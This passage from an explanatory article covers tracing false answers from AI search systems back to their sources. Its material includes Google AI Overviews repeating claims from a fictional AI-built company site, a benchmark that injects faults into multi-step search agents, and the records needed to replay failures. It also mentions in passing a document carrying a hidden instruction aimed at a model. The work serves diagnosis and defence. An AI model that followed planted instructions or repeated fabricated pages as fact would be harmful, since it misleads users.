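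The reporters found no trace of the executives named on the site. Its Texas phone numbers were dead, and other websites listed the same numbers for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message inviting its creator to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The domain registration dated from 2026 and led to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder. The storage company exists as a legal entity, but everything on its website appears to be fictional.

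Google's AI Overview nevertheless presented the company as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award that the site claimed the company had won, the summary listed the company as a recent recipient.

The journalists started from a suspicious page and traced it to the false answers, which is the reverse of context attribution. The model is unlikely to have learned the invented details in training, because the site had existed for only a few months. AI Overviews may still have taken the claims from another page that had copied them. Google could test this by removing the site from its index and repeating the searches, but an outsider could not.

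Other false answers cite pages that do not contain the claim. In the example of the wrong river near Goldsboro, anyone who read the tourism page could see that it did not contain the error. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them.

An unsupported claim could come from a misreading of the cited page, from a page retrieved but not cited, or from the model's memory. The operator cannot tell which by reading the citations, but could find out by removing the cited page, then the other retrieved pages, and measuring the probability of the claim each time.

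### When one search changes the next

If a system searches only once, an investigator has a single context to examine. Many AI agents search several times and use what they read to decide what to look for next. A bad result in the first search can lead the agent to look for the wrong thing in the second, so the passages behind the final answer may all be accurate but about the wrong subject.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, introduced a benchmark for such failures in August 2026. It works as follows:

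1. An agent answers a question that needs facts from several sources, and the program records each query and the documents it returned.
2. The program introduces a fault at one chosen step.
3. The agent resumes from the next step and writes its own later queries, so it may carry the error forward or recover from it.
4. If the final answer is wrong, a diagnostic method has to name the step with the fault.

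Some faults are fairly visible, such as missing documents, irrelevant documents, or an added claim that is false or outdated. Others change a single fact in documents that still look relevant.

In one example, the agent has to name the president of the country that set up a joint commission with Satyo Husodo's birthplace. It first finds that he was born in Indonesia, then that the other country is East Timor, and finally that its president is Francisco Guterres. When the program replaces "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second step's documents, the agent keeps searching, then replies that the documents do not give the president's name.

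Pothuru and colleagues compared four ways of finding the faulty step:

- The *coverage* method picks the earliest step whose documents contain too few words of the correct answer.
- The *judge* is a language model that reads the whole record.
- *Frozen repair* reruns the retrieval for one step, keeps every other step as recorded, and checks whether the agent now answers correctly.
- *Regeneration* repairs one step in the same way but lets the agent redo everything after it.

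The table gives the share of failures for which each method identified exactly the right step. All four methods receive the correct answer, which a real investigator may not have. The results for visible faults come from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, while the single-fact results combine data from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Fault and step | Failures | Coverage | Judge | Frozen repair | Regeneration |
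|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault, step 1 | 43 | 91% | 26% | 51% | Not tested |
| Visible fault, step 2 | 36 | 0% | 25% | 25% | Not tested |
| Visible fault, step 3 | 21 | 0% | 43% | 48% | Not tested |
| One changed fact, step 1 | 91 | 100% | 43% | 88% | 92% |
| One changed fact, step 2 | 51 | 0% | 49% | 59% | 14% |
| One changed fact, step 3 | 35 | 0% | 57% | Not tested | Not tested |

The coverage method's high scores at step 1 mean little, because it attributed 96 of the 100 failures with visible faults to that step. Early documents in a multi-step search seldom contain the final answer, even when nothing is wrong with them.

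Frozen repair and regeneration also favour early steps, because they test the earliest step first and stop as soon as a repair works. This probably explains much of regeneration's drop from 92% to 14%. The fault existed only in the agent's record, not in the document collection. If the fault was at step 2, restarting from step 1 would fetch clean documents for step 2 as well. If the answer then came out right, the method would wrongly identify step 1 as the source of the fault. Testing the latest step first might avoid this. Pothuru and colleagues built that option but had not yet tested it.

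Frozen repair has the opposite problem. If a fault at step 1 misdirected the later searches, correcting only step 1 leaves the misleading later documents in place. When the fault was at step 2, frozen repair found it 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than the judge's 49%. Even with the correct answer supplied, these methods found the faulty step only about half the time when the fault came after the first search.

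Matching the answer's words to a document would often fail too. When the program changed one fact, only 60 of the 177 wrong final answers contained any of the substituted text. The rest were wrong in some other way, as in the East Timor example. Multi-step errors often lose the source's wording, which is what made the glue answer easy to trace.

The agents recovered from 82–84% of the visible faults and about 70% of the changed facts at steps 1 and 2, but only 27% of the changed facts at step 3. These rates may overstate recovery in a deployed system, because a later search in the benchmark could find the original, correct document. A false page in a real index would still be there the next time the agent searched.

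The fault may also not have caused all of the failures. An agent's answers vary from run to run, and Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run a control in which the agent resumes with nothing changed. An investigator replaying a real failure needs the same control before concluding that a repair changed the outcome.

An investigator could apply context attribution backwards through such a record, starting by scoring the passages in the context that produced the final answer. If the highest-scoring passages are accurate but off the subject, the investigator would next examine the query that retrieved them, treating it as the answer and scoring the passages the agent had read before writing it. The benchmark does not test this approach, and an error at any stage would send the investigator to the wrong earlier search.

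### The records a replay needs

The table lists the records an operator should save and what each one makes possible. Most methods also need the records in the rows above their own.

| Record | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The exact answer and its links | Searching for matching text and checking the cited pages |
| The retrieved text as the model received it, in order | Asking another model which passages explain the answer, or scoring them with a stand-in |
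| The full prompt, including instructions and earlier messages | Ablation on the original input instead of an approximation |
| The exact model version, with permission to run it | New answers with passages masked, as in RAGCharacter, or with no context |
| The model's token probabilities for a supplied answer | Leave-one-out, single-passage scores, ContextCite and TracLLM |
| The model's weights | MIRAGE, AT2, AttnTrace and probes of internal activity |
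| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | A fair comparison between new answers and the original |
| Every search query, its results and the agent's decisions | Frozen repair, and attribution of one query at a time |
| A dated copy of the document index | RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and regeneration from an earlier search |

A web address is a poor substitute for the retrieved text, because the page may change and the retriever may have supplied only an excerpt. Even with the original document, a reader may not see everything the model received. Someone looking at the PDF of the paper with the hidden instruction would not see that instruction. The order of the passages also matters, because a model may copy its wording from whichever comes first.

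Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens. They matter most when an investigator removes a passage and generates new answers, since a false answer could disappear by chance even if the passage was irrelevant. Repeating the run several times with and without the passage reduces this risk. Methods that compute the probability of the original answer depend less on these settings because they do not generate a new one. *AttnTrace* likewise found that the temperature used to write an answer had little effect on how well it traced the answer.

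For multi-step systems, the operator has to save the record as the agent works. Pothuru and colleagues define this record as the question, each query with its retrieved documents, the final answer, the correct answer and the amount of text processed, which is enough to resume their agent from any step. But for faults that changed a single fact, they had not saved the later queries and documents in a form they could match step by step with the original run, so they could not measure how often the changed fact had altered later searches. They have since changed the software to save those details.
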